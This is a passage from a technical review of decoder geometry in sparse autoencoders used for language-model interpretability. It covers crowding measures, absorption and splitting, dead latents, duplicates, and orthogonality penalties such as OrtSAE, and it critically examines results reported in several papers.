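Their experiments with 400 small networks show more directly how little we can infer from a ratio near 1. With 400 features in 200 dimensions, networks trained on the fourth power of the error had an R_geom of 1.0002, and untrained random codes had 1.0049. Yet a linear probe could reliably detect every feature with about eight active at once in the trained networks, but only about six in the random codes. The trained networks' relative advantage shrank from 42 percent at 50 dimensions to 18 percent at 400. The experiments covered only one family of tasks, and the researchers do not claim that these magnitudes carry over to language models.

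### Spread left over from initialization

Training usually starts from random decoder directions. When m is much larger than n, these are already close to the Welch floor, so training can barely improve the averages but could make them much worse. A decoder that hardly moved from its starting point would score very well.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, gives a reason to suspect that this happens. Yang trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, where n = 768, and saved about 55 checkpoints over 20,000 steps. To follow latents through training, Yang compared their activations on 50,000 tokens instead of their decoder directions, explaining that matches between decoder directions are nearly saturated when m exceeds n. Size alone can't cause this saturation, because a direction's best match in an independent random dictionary of this size would have a cosine of only about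 0.13. More likely, many decoder directions stay close to where they started.

The latents' activation patterns changed much more. In the TopK SAE, the best matches between early and final patterns had an average cosine similarity of about 0.13 for the first 200 steps. The similarity began to rise around step 261 and was close to 1 by step 15,000. Yang also measured each latent's purity, the share of its 100 strongest tokens that have the same part of speech. Purity at step 46 was almost uncorrelated with final purity (a rank correlation of 0.03), but by step 1,000 the correlation was 0.41. The tenth of latents with the highest purity at step 1,000 ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the lowest tenth and 0.22 for randomly chosen tokens. Latents can therefore acquire a stable role early in training, and a latent may have learned something even if its decoder direction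 is near its random start.

But leftover randomness can hide crowding. Suppose every final direction has a cosine of 0.9 with its starting direction. The learned part then makes up only 0.19 of the final direction's squared length. If the learned parts of two latents have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, this adds 0.19 × 0.5 = 0.095 to the cosine between their decoder directions, which is less than the 0.13 that a random direction typically has with its nearest neighbour in a dictionary of this size. A nearest-neighbour measure could therefore easily miss the overlap.

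The remedy is to save the initial decoder. Each latent keeps its column number during training, so researchers can compute the cosine between its initial and final directions without having to match latents first. They can also subtract from each final direction its component along the initial one, rescale the remainder and apply the same measures to it, leaving out latents that hardly moved.

### Confounds and remedies

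Dictionaries of different widths are hard to compare directly because, even for random directions, nearest-neighbour cosines and coherence rise with the width m, while the ratio to the Welch floor falls. One remedy is to compare each decoder with a set of random directions of the same shape. Another is to draw random subsets of equal size from each dictionary, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for effective rank. Subsets work for averages and spectra but not for finding duplicates, because if a latent has a duplicate, a random half of the dictionary includes that duplicate only about half the time.

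Dead latents that keep their random starting directions pull every average toward the random value, and they affect pairwise averages disproportionately. In the dictionary that Shi and colleagues describe, 12 million of the 34 million latents are live, so only about an eighth of all pairs consist of two live latents. Researchers should count how often each latent fires on a large sample of text, remove the dead columns and report how many they removed. Borobia and colleagues could not do this because they used no activations, and they warn that two SAEs that compute the same function could receive different scores as a result.

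Leverage depends on a column's length as well as its direction. If one percent of the columns in a random decoder with 16,384 latents shrank to a fifth of their length, R_geom would rise to about 1.23, higher than for any of the 40 released matrices, even though no direction had changed. In the experiments with small networks, those trained on squared error had an R_geom of 18.6 to 32.3, which Borobia and colleagues attribute to unequal column lengths. Dividing every column by its length before computing anything removes this effect.

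If all latents share a direction, the mean cosines rise even if no two latents are close. The length of the average of all the columns shows whether there is such a direction. It is about 1/√m for random directions, or 0.008 for 16,384 latents, but 0.2 if every column has a shared component of 0.2. If the component is positive in some latents and negative in others, it may cancel in the average, but the largest singular value will still be unusually high. It is best to report each measure for the original decoder and again after removing the common direction from every column and rescaling.

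**Rare and frequent latents.** All the measures give a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 the same weight as one that fires on every third token. Overlap between two frequent latents is likely to cause interference much more often. In the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, features' base firing probabilities range from 0.0005 to 0.4. If features fired independently, two that each had the highest probability would occur together 640,000 times as often as two that each had the lowest. A weighted mean squared cosine takes this into account:

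q_w = Σ_{i≠j} w_i w_j (d_i · d_j)² / Σ_{i≠j} w_i w_j

where w_i is the fraction of tokens on which latent i fires. The product w_i w_j is only an estimate of how often two latents fire together, and measured co-firing rates are better when they are available. The unweighted score is still worth reporting, because crowding among rare latents may reveal splitting that the weighted score hides.

### Computing the scores cheaply

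Most of these numbers don't require the m-by-m Gram matrix. The n-by-n matrix

DDᵀ = Σ_j d_j d_jᵀ

has the same nonzero eigenvalues, σ_i², and a program can build it by adding up the columns in blocks. For n = 768 it takes 2.4 megabytes, however many latents there are, compared with four terabytes for the Gram matrix of a million latents. Building DDᵀ is also faster by a factor of m/n, which is about 1,300 for a million latents.

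Its eigenvalues give every version of effective rank. The mean squared cosine doesn't even require them, because the squared entries of DDᵀ add up to the same total as those of the Gram matrix:

q = (Σ_{a,b} (DDᵀ)²_{ab} − m) / (m(m − 1))

For three copies and one perpendicular direction, DDᵀ has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so q = (9 + 1 − 4)/12 = 0.5, as before. The weighted version uses Σ_j w_j d_j d_jᵀ in place of DDᵀ and subtracts Σ_j w_j² instead of m. Computing the leverages takes one inversion of DDᵀ and then one product per latent. Borobia and colleagues report that their whole calculation takes seconds per dictionary.

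For random directions, nearly all of the σ_i² lie between (√(m/n) − 1)² and (√(m/n) + 1)², or about 13 and 32 for 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions. A shared component of 0.2 gives a value of about 655, far above this range. Values well below 13 correspond to axes that the dictionary uses less than random directions would.

The mean absolute cosine, the uniformity loss and the nearest-neighbour measures can't be computed from DDᵀ, but most of them can be estimated well by sampling. A million random pairs give the mean absolute cosine of a nearly random decoder to within about 0.00002. Comparing 1,000 randomly chosen latents with the entire dictionary gives ρ_mm with an error of about 0.0004 if the directions are close to random. Sampling is unreliable for coherence because it will probably miss the closest pair, and finding that pair for certain generally means checking every pair in blocks.

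## Do crowded decoders go with known failures of sparse autoencoders?

Failed training may be one reason a decoder's directions are more crowded than random ones. On artificial data with known features, researchers have shown that some failures raise the cosines between decoder directions, and that strongly overlapping features can also cause failures. For SAEs trained on language models, they have found only correlations, some of which are the opposite of what this explanation would predict.

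### Cosines produced by splitting and absorption

Suppose an SAE divides a feature with direction f among several latents. The direction of latent i is then

d_i = (f + a·u_i) / √(1 + a²)

where u_i is the part specific to that latent, perpendicular to f and to the other specific parts, and a is its size relative to f. Any two of these latents have a cosine of 1/(1 + a²). If the feature has no finer structure, a is 0 and the latents are parallel. They may still never fire together if their encoder vectors differ.

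In absorption, the specific latent also supplies the general feature on inputs where both apply, as the latent for "short" did with "starts with S". Its direction becomes

(d_specific + c·d_general) / √(1 + c²)

where c is the strength of the general feature relative to the specific one on those inputs. If the two features are perpendicular, the specific latent's cosine with the general latent rises from 0 to c/√(1 + c²). That is 0.45 for c = 0.5, 0.71 for c = 1 and 0.89 for c = 2. Two specific latents that have absorbed the same general feature have a cosine of c²/(1 + c²) with each other.

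| Failure | Pair of latents | Cosine | Do they fire together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, a = 0 | Two parts of one feature | 1 | Rarely or never |
| Splitting, a = 1 | Two parts of one feature | 0.5 | Rarely or never |
| Absorption, c = 1 | General and specific | 0.71 | No |
| Absorption, c = 1 | Two specific latents | 0.5 | Only if both specific features are present |
| Composition | "Red triangle" and "red square" | 0.5 | Only if both shapes are present |

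A cosine of 0.5 is therefore consistent with three failures. It can also occur in an SAE with no failure, if the model's own feature directions overlap that much or if a curved feature needs several neighbouring latents. Firing patterns help narrow down the explanation. A general latent that never fires when its nearest neighbours do is a candidate for absorption, but confirming this requires evidence that the general feature is present on those inputs.

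Absorption is easy to miss in the usual summary statistics. Suppose that in a dictionary of 16,384 otherwise random latents in 768 dimensions, 1,000 general features have each been absorbed by eight specific latents with c = 1. More than half of all latents then have a neighbour at 0.71, and ρ_mm rises from 0.15 to about 0.46, but the mean absolute cosine, c_dec, rises by only 0.00014. A count of latents with a neighbour above 0.9 would include none of them, because c would have to exceed 2.

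### Why a low L0 mixes features

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study a failure that can affect every latent in an SAE. If the SAE is allowed to activate fewer latents than there are features in the input, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing parts of several features into each latent.

The smallest example has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE that can activate only one latent at a time. Feature 1 is present alone on 40 percent of inputs, both features are present on another 40 percent, and neither is present on the rest. With the correct decoder directions, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present, so the expected squared error is 0.4. If the first latent's decoder direction, d_1, mixes features 1 and 2 in the proportions 0.6 to 0.4, the error falls to 0.154.

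This comparison keeps d_2 fixed at feature 2. An SAE that can change both directions does even better with d_1 = f_1 and d_2 = (f_1 + f_2)/√2, which reconstruct every input exactly. Since feature 2 never occurs without feature 1 in this example, the perfect solution is absorption with c = 1, and the two decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71.

A more general proof covers any number of perpendicular features. Suppose latent i fires on an input where feature j is also present, but the limit on active latents excludes latent j. Tilting d_i by a small amount ε toward feature j lowers the squared error on that input by about 2ε·s_i·s_j, where s_i and s_j are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the tilt raises the squared error by at most an amount proportional to ε². For a small enough ε, the total error therefore falls, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of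 the loss.

#### Experiments with known features

To test this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f_0, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. They used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch, so the average number per input can be a fraction.

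With an L0 of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the SAE moved away from the correct dictionary even when training started there. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f_0, but no component of one another. With a correlation of −0.4, this component was negative. Lowering L0 further increased the mixing, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the true features.

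This is good evidence that a low L0 causes mixing, because the SAE started at the correct solution and training moved it away. But the proof doesn't fully explain the pattern. It predicts positive mixing whenever two features occur together and one latent is excluded, but the experiments found no mixing at zero correlation and negative mixing at negative correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the tilt reverses for anticorrelated features, but this doesn't follow from their formula, since both strengths are positive.

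The mismatch probably arises because the SAE in the proof has no biases. A trained SAE can use its offset b to supply the average amount of a missing feature. Tilting a latent then helps only if the missing feature tends to be stronger or weaker than average when that latent fires, so the mixing has the same sign as the correlation.

A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a stated true L0 of 11, though the firing probabilities given in the paper add up to only about 9.9. At an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and those for frequent features were damaged most. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct dictionary and the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct dictionary did.

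Researchers commonly compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity. That comparison would lead them to reject the correct dictionary in this experiment whenever L0 is below its true value.

An L0 of 18 also produced mixed latents, though many other latents were still correct. The proofs cover only an L0 that is too low, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the results at high L0 simply as degenerate solutions. This may be because spare latents can cancel unwanted components. Mixed dictionaries could then reconstruct the data as well as the correct one, so the loss would not favour it.

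### Using c_dec to choose L0

Mixing a common feature into many latents should raise c_dec. In the experiments with 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs from five random initializations at each L0, and c_dec was lowest near the true L0.

When the features are perpendicular, this result follows partly from the definition of c_dec. The correct dictionary has a c_dec of zero, the lowest possible value. But any other set of 50 perpendicular directions in the 100-dimensional space would also have a c_dec of zero, so reaching the minimum doesn't prove that the SAE has found the features.

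A repeat with 50 features in 40 dimensions is a better test because the features have to overlap. The Welch floor on their mean squared cosine is 0.0051, so even the correct dictionary has a c_dec above zero. Across five initializations, c_dec was again lowest at roughly the true L0.

They also trained SAEs with only 25 latents on data with 50 features. An SAE this small should represent the 25 most frequent features, which have a combined L0 of 7.6, and c_dec was lowest near that value. The latents were cleaner there than at other L0 values but still contained parts of the features that had no latent. The lowest c_dec in a series of SAEs can therefore indicate the best L0 for their width, but it doesn't show that any of them has learned the right features.

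c_dec also changes little with weak mixing when the other cosines are not zero. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, random cosines have a standard deviation of about 0.021. If every latent contained the same extra feature with a coefficient of 0.05, c_dec would rise by less than one percent. A coefficient of 0.1 would raise it by about 11 percent, and 0.2 would more than double it. Mixing outweighs the random cosines only at coefficients above roughly 0.14, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that it "typically dominates the random superposition noise".

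#### Language-model SAEs

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged their SAEs by sparse probing. A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only a few latents to recognize, for example, a topic or a grammatical property. If an SAE has one clean latent for the property, the probe should work well. They tested the probes on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks and looked for the L0 with the best average performance.

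The first version of the paper, from August 2025, relied mainly on a different statistic and treated c_dec as an alternative. That statistic is the (r·b)-th largest inner product between every decoder direction and every activation in a batch, after subtracting the SAE's offset, where b is the number of inputs in the batch and r is a chosen rank. If most latents are clean and inactive, their inner products should be close to zero, so a value near zero for a suitable r is a good sign. This statistic measures overlap between the decoder and the data, whereas c_dec needs only the decoder. The revised version, for ICML 2026, uses c_dec instead.

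In the August 2025 version, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B, with three initializations for each L0. Probing performance peaked at an L0 of around 200 for both models. The projection statistic had a clear minimum for Llama, but for Gemma it was nearly flat around its minimum, so they used the bend just before the sharp rise at low L0. That bend was also near 200.

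At layer 12 of Gemma, the statistic pointed to an L0 of 200 to 250 for BatchTopK SAEs at every rank r tested. For JumpReLU SAEs, in which every latent learns its own firing threshold, it had a clear minimum in the same range only when r was about half the number of latents. At high L0, the statistic hardly rose for JumpReLU, and probing performance held up better than for BatchTopK.

These results show a correlation between the decoder's geometry and probing performance as L0 varies. They don't establish that 200 is the true L0. Probing tests only properties that have labelled data, and it uses only the most useful latents for each task, so performance could peak while many other latents are still mixed. There may not be a single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, most inner products were closer to zero than at 200, but a group of large ones had appeared. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that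 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

c_dec is useful for comparing SAEs that differ only in L0. It can help detect an L0 that is much too low, but it is nearly flat just above the correct value, so it distinguishes poorly between a correct L0 and a slightly high one. A single score from a released SAE is much less informative, because we don't know how much lower it would be at a better L0.

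Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimize c_dec. This worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. c_dec responds to a change in L0 only after many training steps, so the procedure can easily overshoot. If L0 drops too far even briefly, the SAE may never recover.

### Overlapping features and dead latents

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that strongly overlapping directions cause latents to die.

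Chaudhry and colleagues start from the best sparse code for each activation, given a fixed decoder and an L1 penalty. How much that code changes when the activation changes slightly depends on the Gram matrix of the active latents, especially its smallest eigenvalue. For two active latents with a cosine of r, the eigenvalues are 1 + r and 1 − r. At r = 0.9 the smaller one is 0.1, so the code can respond sharply to small changes in the activation. A one-step encoder has difficulty following such changes. They argue that training then pushes some latents below the ReLU threshold, where they receive no gradient and stay dead.

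This mechanism applies to latents that fire together. Split latents mostly fire separately, as do the general and absorbing latents in a pair, so their high cosine similarities should cause little instability of this kind.

#### The controlled experiment

Chaudhry and colleagues built 1,024 artificial features in 256 dimensions. Each feature combined its own random direction with one direction shared by all the features. The amount of sharing, ρ, set the approximate cosine between every pair. Each activation was a sum of 16 features with strengths between 1 and 3. Chaudhry and colleagues report detailed results for ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9.

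At ρ = 0, all the types of SAE tested worked reasonably well. At ρ = 0.9, a TopK SAE lost 97.7 percent of its latents with an L0 of 16 and 96.5 percent with an L0 of 32. The paper's own design, the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), adds a penalty on squared activations and lowers the L1 penalty for latents that are often active. It lost about 41 percent of its latents in both cases, and it explained more variance than TopK at the same L0 (67 percent against 55 percent at an L0 of 32).

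Chaudhry and colleagues set ρ themselves, so their experiment supports a causal claim about overlap between the data's true features. It doesn't show that a crowded trained decoder causes latents to die. The TopK SAE also had no auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents. Such losses are common in practice, but they were left out to compare the designs without extra help.

The ρ = 0.9 condition is also extreme, with the features having a participation ratio of only about 1.2 in 256 dimensions. The 16 active features add up along their shared direction, which contributes about 30 to a typical activation's length, while their individual parts contribute about 2.6. Every activation therefore has a large and nearly constant offset. TopK may have kept choosing the latents that best matched this offset, which would leave the others dead even if the features were not especially hard to tell apart.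 A run with the average activation subtracted would help to show whether the latents died because of the offset or because the features were hard to tell apart.

#### Dead latents in trained SAEs

Chaudhry and colleagues also compared TopK and AEN-SAE on language models. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-70M, where n = 512, and with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, where n = 4,096. The table gives the 90th percentile of the latents' nearest-neighbour cosines. For random directions, this would be about 0.19 in the Pythia SAEs and 0.08 in the Llama SAEs.

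| Model and approximate L0 | SAE | Dead latents | 90th percentile of nearest-neighbour cosine | Coherence | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 16 | TopK | 2.3% | 0.33 | 0.99 | 68% |
| Pythia-70M, 16 | AEN-SAE | 6.6% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 63% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | TopK | 13.9% | 0.33 | 0.99 | 76% |
| Pythia-70M, 32 | AEN-SAE | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | TopK | 88.0% | 0.31 | 1.00 | 51% |
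| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | AEN-SAE | 55.4% | 0.14 | 0.59 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | TopK | 80.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | AEN-SAE | 39.3% | 0.22 | 0.99 | 47% |

The more crowded decoder did not consistently have more dead latents. It had more on Llama and on Pythia at an L0 of about 16, but far fewer on Pythia at an L0 of about 32. Dead latents didn't consistently increase with coherence either, since TopK had the higher coherence in every comparison but fewer dead latents in one of them. The two designs also differ in much more than crowding, so even a consistent pattern would not have shown that crowding was the cause.

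The paper is inconsistent about which values are good. It marks a higher 90th percentile as better for Pythia, on the reasoning that AEN-SAE spreads activity over groups of related latents, but marks a lower one as better for Llama.

Dead latents also distort these percentiles. Only a fifth of the latents in TopK on Llama at an L0 of 128 are alive. If dead latents keep roughly random directions, the 90th percentile represents a middling live latent for TopK, but one with an unusually close neighbour for AEN-SAE. The live latents of the two SAEs therefore probably differ in crowding even more than the table suggests.

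### Duplicates and agreement between runs

Exact or near-exact copies use up latents without adding directions, so they seem to be the clearest case of harmful crowding. But they can also improve an SAE's score on another common quality test, which measures whether separate training runs learn the same dictionary.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measures decoder agreement between two runs by matching their latents one to one and averaging the cosines of the matched pairs. It measures activation agreement the same way, using correlations instead of cosines. On artificial data, decoder agreement had a correlation of 0.90 with recovery of the true directions, so high agreement is usually a sign of good recovery.

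Choi and colleagues' method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), computes the code for each input by solving the L1 problem with an iterative algorithm instead of using an encoder. It then refits the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty, to undo the shrinkage it causes. It also penalizes high cosines between latents active on the same input. They tested versions without the last two parts on Pythia-160M and on CLIP, a model trained on images and text. All the dictionaries had 12,288 latents in 768 dimensions and an L0 of roughly 128.

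| Model | Version | Duplicates | Dead latents | Decoder agreement | Activation agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Iterative coding only | 9,270 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| CLIP | With refitting | 5,564 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| CLIP | With similarity penalty | 56 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| CLIP | With both | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | Iterative coding only | 2,144 | 9,767 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-160M | With refitting | 3,191 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
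| Pythia-160M | With similarity penalty | 239 | 8,652 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-160M | With both | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

On CLIP, agreement between runs is higher for the version in which three quarters of the latents are duplicates than for the full method. The version with refitting has thousands of duplicates, but it also scores higher than the full method on both kinds of agreement in both models.

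Copies can raise decoder agreement even when the runs find no new directions. Suppose two runs both find the same 1,000 directions exactly, while their other 11,288 latents match with an average cosine of 0.6. The agreement is 0.63. If each run replaces 4,000 of the poorly matched latents with copies, so that each of the 1,000 directions appears five times, the agreement rises to 0.76. This seems to have at least partly happened in the experiment. When Choi and colleagues removed duplicates from the version with refitting, its decoder agreement fell, while that of the full method stayed high.

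Adding the similarity penalty to the version with refitting cut duplicates from 5,564 to 1 on CLIP and from 3,191 to 0 on Pythia. The L1 penalty was also retuned for each version to keep L0 comparable, but this is unlikely to explain so large a change. A duplicate count detects redundancy well because it measures it directly, and agreement between runs is hard to interpret without that count.

Duplicates are a less reliable guide to how useful an SAE is. According to Choi and colleagues, the SAEs most prone to duplicates are those with an L1 penalty and MP-SAE, which selects latents by matching pursuit. In their sparse probing tests of seven types of SAE, including their own, MP-SAE did best on CLIP and worst on Pythia-160M and GPT-2 when each probe used five latents. The CLIP result suggests that duplicates don't generally harm probing, though the types of SAE differ in much besides the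 number of duplicates.

#### The same cosines without an obvious failure

One of their examples from CLIP closely matches the geometry of absorption. An SAE with an L1 penalty had a general latent for beer bottles and other beer-related objects. In the ConSDL dictionary, five latents had cosines above 0.7 with that latent and about 0.5 with one another. We would expect almost exactly these cosines if each of the five combined the general direction and its own specific direction in equal amounts.

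Choi and colleagues interpret the five latents as finer concepts, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. The latents responded to different parts of an image, and any two of them fired together on 36 to 57 percent of the images where at least one fired. They found a similar group in a larger ConSDL dictionary, where six latents responded to features of golden retrievers, including fur, tails and muzzle shapes. A smaller ConSDL dictionary had a single latent for the breed.

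Whether this is splitting or useful detail depends on whether CLIP itself represents bottle necks and bubbles separately.

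## What happens when decoder directions are pushed apart during training?

If splitting, absorption and composition raise the cosines between decoder directions, an obvious remedy is to make high cosines costly during training. Researchers do this by adding a penalty P(D) to the SAE's loss:

reconstruction error + sparsity term + γP(D)

The weight γ sets the strength of the penalty P(D). P(D) doesn't depend on the data, so the trained decoder is a compromise between fitting the data and keeping the penalty low.

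### The push on a close pair

Let r be the cosine between d_i and d_j, and let the penalty be r². Both directions have length one, so d_i can only move along the unit sphere. The gradient along the sphere is 2r(d_j − r·d_i), and training moves d_i against it, away from d_j. This push has strength 2r√(1 − r²). It is 0.2 at a cosine of 0.1, reaches its maximum of 1 at 0.71, and falls to 0.28 at 0.99. The push is zero for exact copies, but the penalty starts to separate them if they differ even slightly.

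The reconstruction error pulls the other way. Suppose a specific feature never occurs without a general one, both have strength 1, and they occur together on a fraction p of inputs. The SAE fires only the specific latent there. If this latent's direction is tilted by an angle φ from the specific feature toward the general one, the squared error on those inputs is 1 − sin 2φ. Without a penalty the best tilt is 45 degrees, which is absorption with its cosine of 0.71. Adding a penalty of w·sin²φ changes the best tilt to

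tan 2φ = 2p/w

With w = 2p the cosine falls to 0.38, and with w = 20p it falls to 0.05. The same penalty separates a rare pair much further than a frequent one because w doesn't depend on how often the latents fire. Separation also leaves part of the activation unexplained. Ideally, the SAE would then reduce its loss by firing the general latent as well, which would end the absorption.

### Which pairs each penalty moves

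When the penalty is the sum of squared cosines over all pairs, the combined push on latent i depends only on (DDᵀ − I)d_i. In a tight frame, DDᵀ is a multiple of the identity, so this vector is parallel to d_i and does not move it along the unit sphere. For example, the penalty would leave 16 copies of an orthonormal basis unchanged. In effect, it evens out the decoder's singular values.

The alternatives are to penalize only each latent's largest cosine or to use the uniformity loss. The table compares them for a latent with one neighbour at a cosine of 0.7, among 65,536 otherwise random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

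| Penalty | Push from the close neighbour ÷ push from all other latents | What it mainly moves |
|---|---|---|
| Squared cosine, all pairs | 0.09 | Latents along overused axes |
| Largest cosine per latent | Only nearest neighbours push | Each latent and its nearest neighbour |
| Uniformity loss, t = 2 | 0.05 | Latents that share a component of the same sign |
| Uniformity loss, t = 8 | About 180 | The closest pairs |

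At t = 2, the uniformity loss pushes even perpendicular directions apart, and tens of thousands of these small pushes together outweigh the push from one close neighbour. Once the directions sum to zero, most of the small pushes cancel and the ratio rises to about 0.5. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) applies a related measure, hyperspherical energy, to a language model's weights rather than to an SAE decoder.

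Most of the all-pairs penalty can't be removed. The mean squared cosine is 0.000434 for random directions in a decoder of this size, and the Welch floor is 96.5 percent of that, at 0.000419. If the penalty stops falling near this floor, that doesn't show that γ is too small. The minimum of the largest-cosine penalty has no such simple formula, but it is also above zero here, because n dimensions can hold at most 2n directions whose pairwise cosines are all zero or negative.

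### OrtSAE

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) randomly divide the latents into K chunks at each training step and find each latent's largest signed cosine with another latent in its chunk. They penalize the average of the squares of these cosines over all latents. Because the cosine is signed, the penalty does not treat opposite directions as redundant.

The chunks keep the computation manageable. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has 2.1 billion pairs, but splitting it into eight chunks of 8,192 leaves only 268 million to compare. With the chunk size fixed, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to m instead of its square. However, a latent and its nearest neighbour land in the same chunk on only about one step in eight, which weakens the push on the pairs that matter most.

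The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens, γ = 0.25 and eight values of L0 from 25 to 130. OrtSAE is a BatchTopK SAE with the penalty added. Korznikov and colleagues compared it with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, and a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries so that a small first group of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own. They repeated the comparison at an L0 of 70 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and of Llama 3 8B:

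| Model | SAE | Variance explained | Mean largest signed cosine | Composition | Absorption | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.371 | 0.144 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
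| Llama 3 8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.490 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3 8B | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

Random directions would have a mean largest cosine similarity of about 0.09 in the Gemma SAEs and 0.07 in the Llama SAEs, so OrtSAE's penalty removes most of the excess above these levels, as intended.

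Reconstruction gets only slightly worse. OrtSAE explains 0.7 percentage points less variance than BatchTopK in both models. At layer 12 with an L0 of 70, replacing Gemma's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raises the next-token loss from 2.4533 to 2.5312 for BatchTopK and 2.5319 for OrtSAE. The loss for the Matryoshka SAE is 2.5321, so OrtSAE's advantage over it is much smaller on this measure than on explained variance.

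The effect on training time is harder to judge. Korznikov and colleagues report an overhead of 4 percent, but that figure is for a version that uses 64 chunks and computes the penalty on every fifth step. With the eight chunks used in the main experiments, computing the penalty on every fifth step added 36 minutes to a 325-minute run. If all the extra time comes from the penalty, computing it on every step would lengthen the run by about half.

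#### The four headline figures

The abstract of *OrtSAE* (ICLR 2026) claims 9 percent more distinct features, 65 percent less absorption, 15 percent less composition and a 6 percent improvement in removing spurious correlations. These figures compare OrtSAE with traditional SAEs at layer 12.

Korznikov and colleagues call a latent unique if its cosine with every latent in the other SAE is below 0.2. By this test, 9 percent of OrtSAE's latents had no counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE, while 1.5 percent of the BatchTopK SAE's latents had none in OrtSAE. Calling these latents "distinct" does not mean that OrtSAE found 9 percent more features, because a random direction would also pass the test. Its best match among 65,536 directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. The count can therefore include latents that the penalty has pushed into empty parts of the space, whether or not they represent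 anything. Some of OrtSAE's unique latents may well be real discoveries, since Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that such SAEs have "orphan" latents with no close counterpart and that these are often interpretable. A second BatchTopK run would have shown how many unique latents to expect without the penalty.

The composition score has a similar problem. It comes from a meta-SAE, a smaller SAE trained to reconstruct the first SAE's decoder directions from 16,384 shared directions, using an average of four for each. The score is the share of variance that the meta-SAE explains, so lower is better. Nearly perpendicular directions are hard to reconstruct from a few shared ones, whatever features they represent. The meta-SAE has a quarter as many shared directions as the decoder has directions, so it could explain about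 25 percent of the variance even in a random decoder by copying a quarter of them. OrtSAE's scores of 0.340 and 0.316 are not far above that.

Absorption is better evidence because it depends on which latents fire. At layer 20 it fell by 57 percent in Gemma and 53 percent in Llama. When Korznikov and colleagues weakened the penalty by going from 4 chunks to 64, the mean largest cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.20 and absorption rose from 0.15 to 0.20. This supports a causal effect, although the absolute values are puzzling. The drop reported for layer 12, 0.17 or 65 percent, would put OrtSAE's absorption near 0.09, well below the 0.15 reported with 4 chunks.

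Even this test is not entirely independent of the penalty. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the first-letter benchmark measures partial absorption by counting at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the direction of a probe trained to detect the letter. If a penalty made the SAE spread the general feature over many latents, the score would improve without the general latent firing more often. This probably explains only part of the improvement, because the cosine threshold is far below the 0.71 of strong absorption.

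The remaining tests are less directly related to the decoder's geometry, and OrtSAE improved less on them. One test removes a spurious correlation by switching off latents for a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. OrtSAE did better than BatchTopK on this test, but not better than Matryoshka. It gained slightly on a related test of whether switching off latents affects only the intended class. It did not improve on sparse probing, automated interpretability scores, or RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without changing the others.

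### Penalizing every pair

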